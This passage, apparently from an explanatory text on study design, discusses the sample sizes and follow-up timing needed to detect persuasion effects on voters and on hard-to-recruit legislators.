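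people in each group, or about 8,800 in all. The researchers should also question them again a few weeks later, since an effect that fades by the next day would hardly influence a vote.

A sample of the general public would include very few legislators or their advisers, whose beliefs affect the law most directly. These people are hard to recruit in large numbers. With 200 of them in each group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 13 percentage points or more, so it might miss an effect large enough to decide a close vote.
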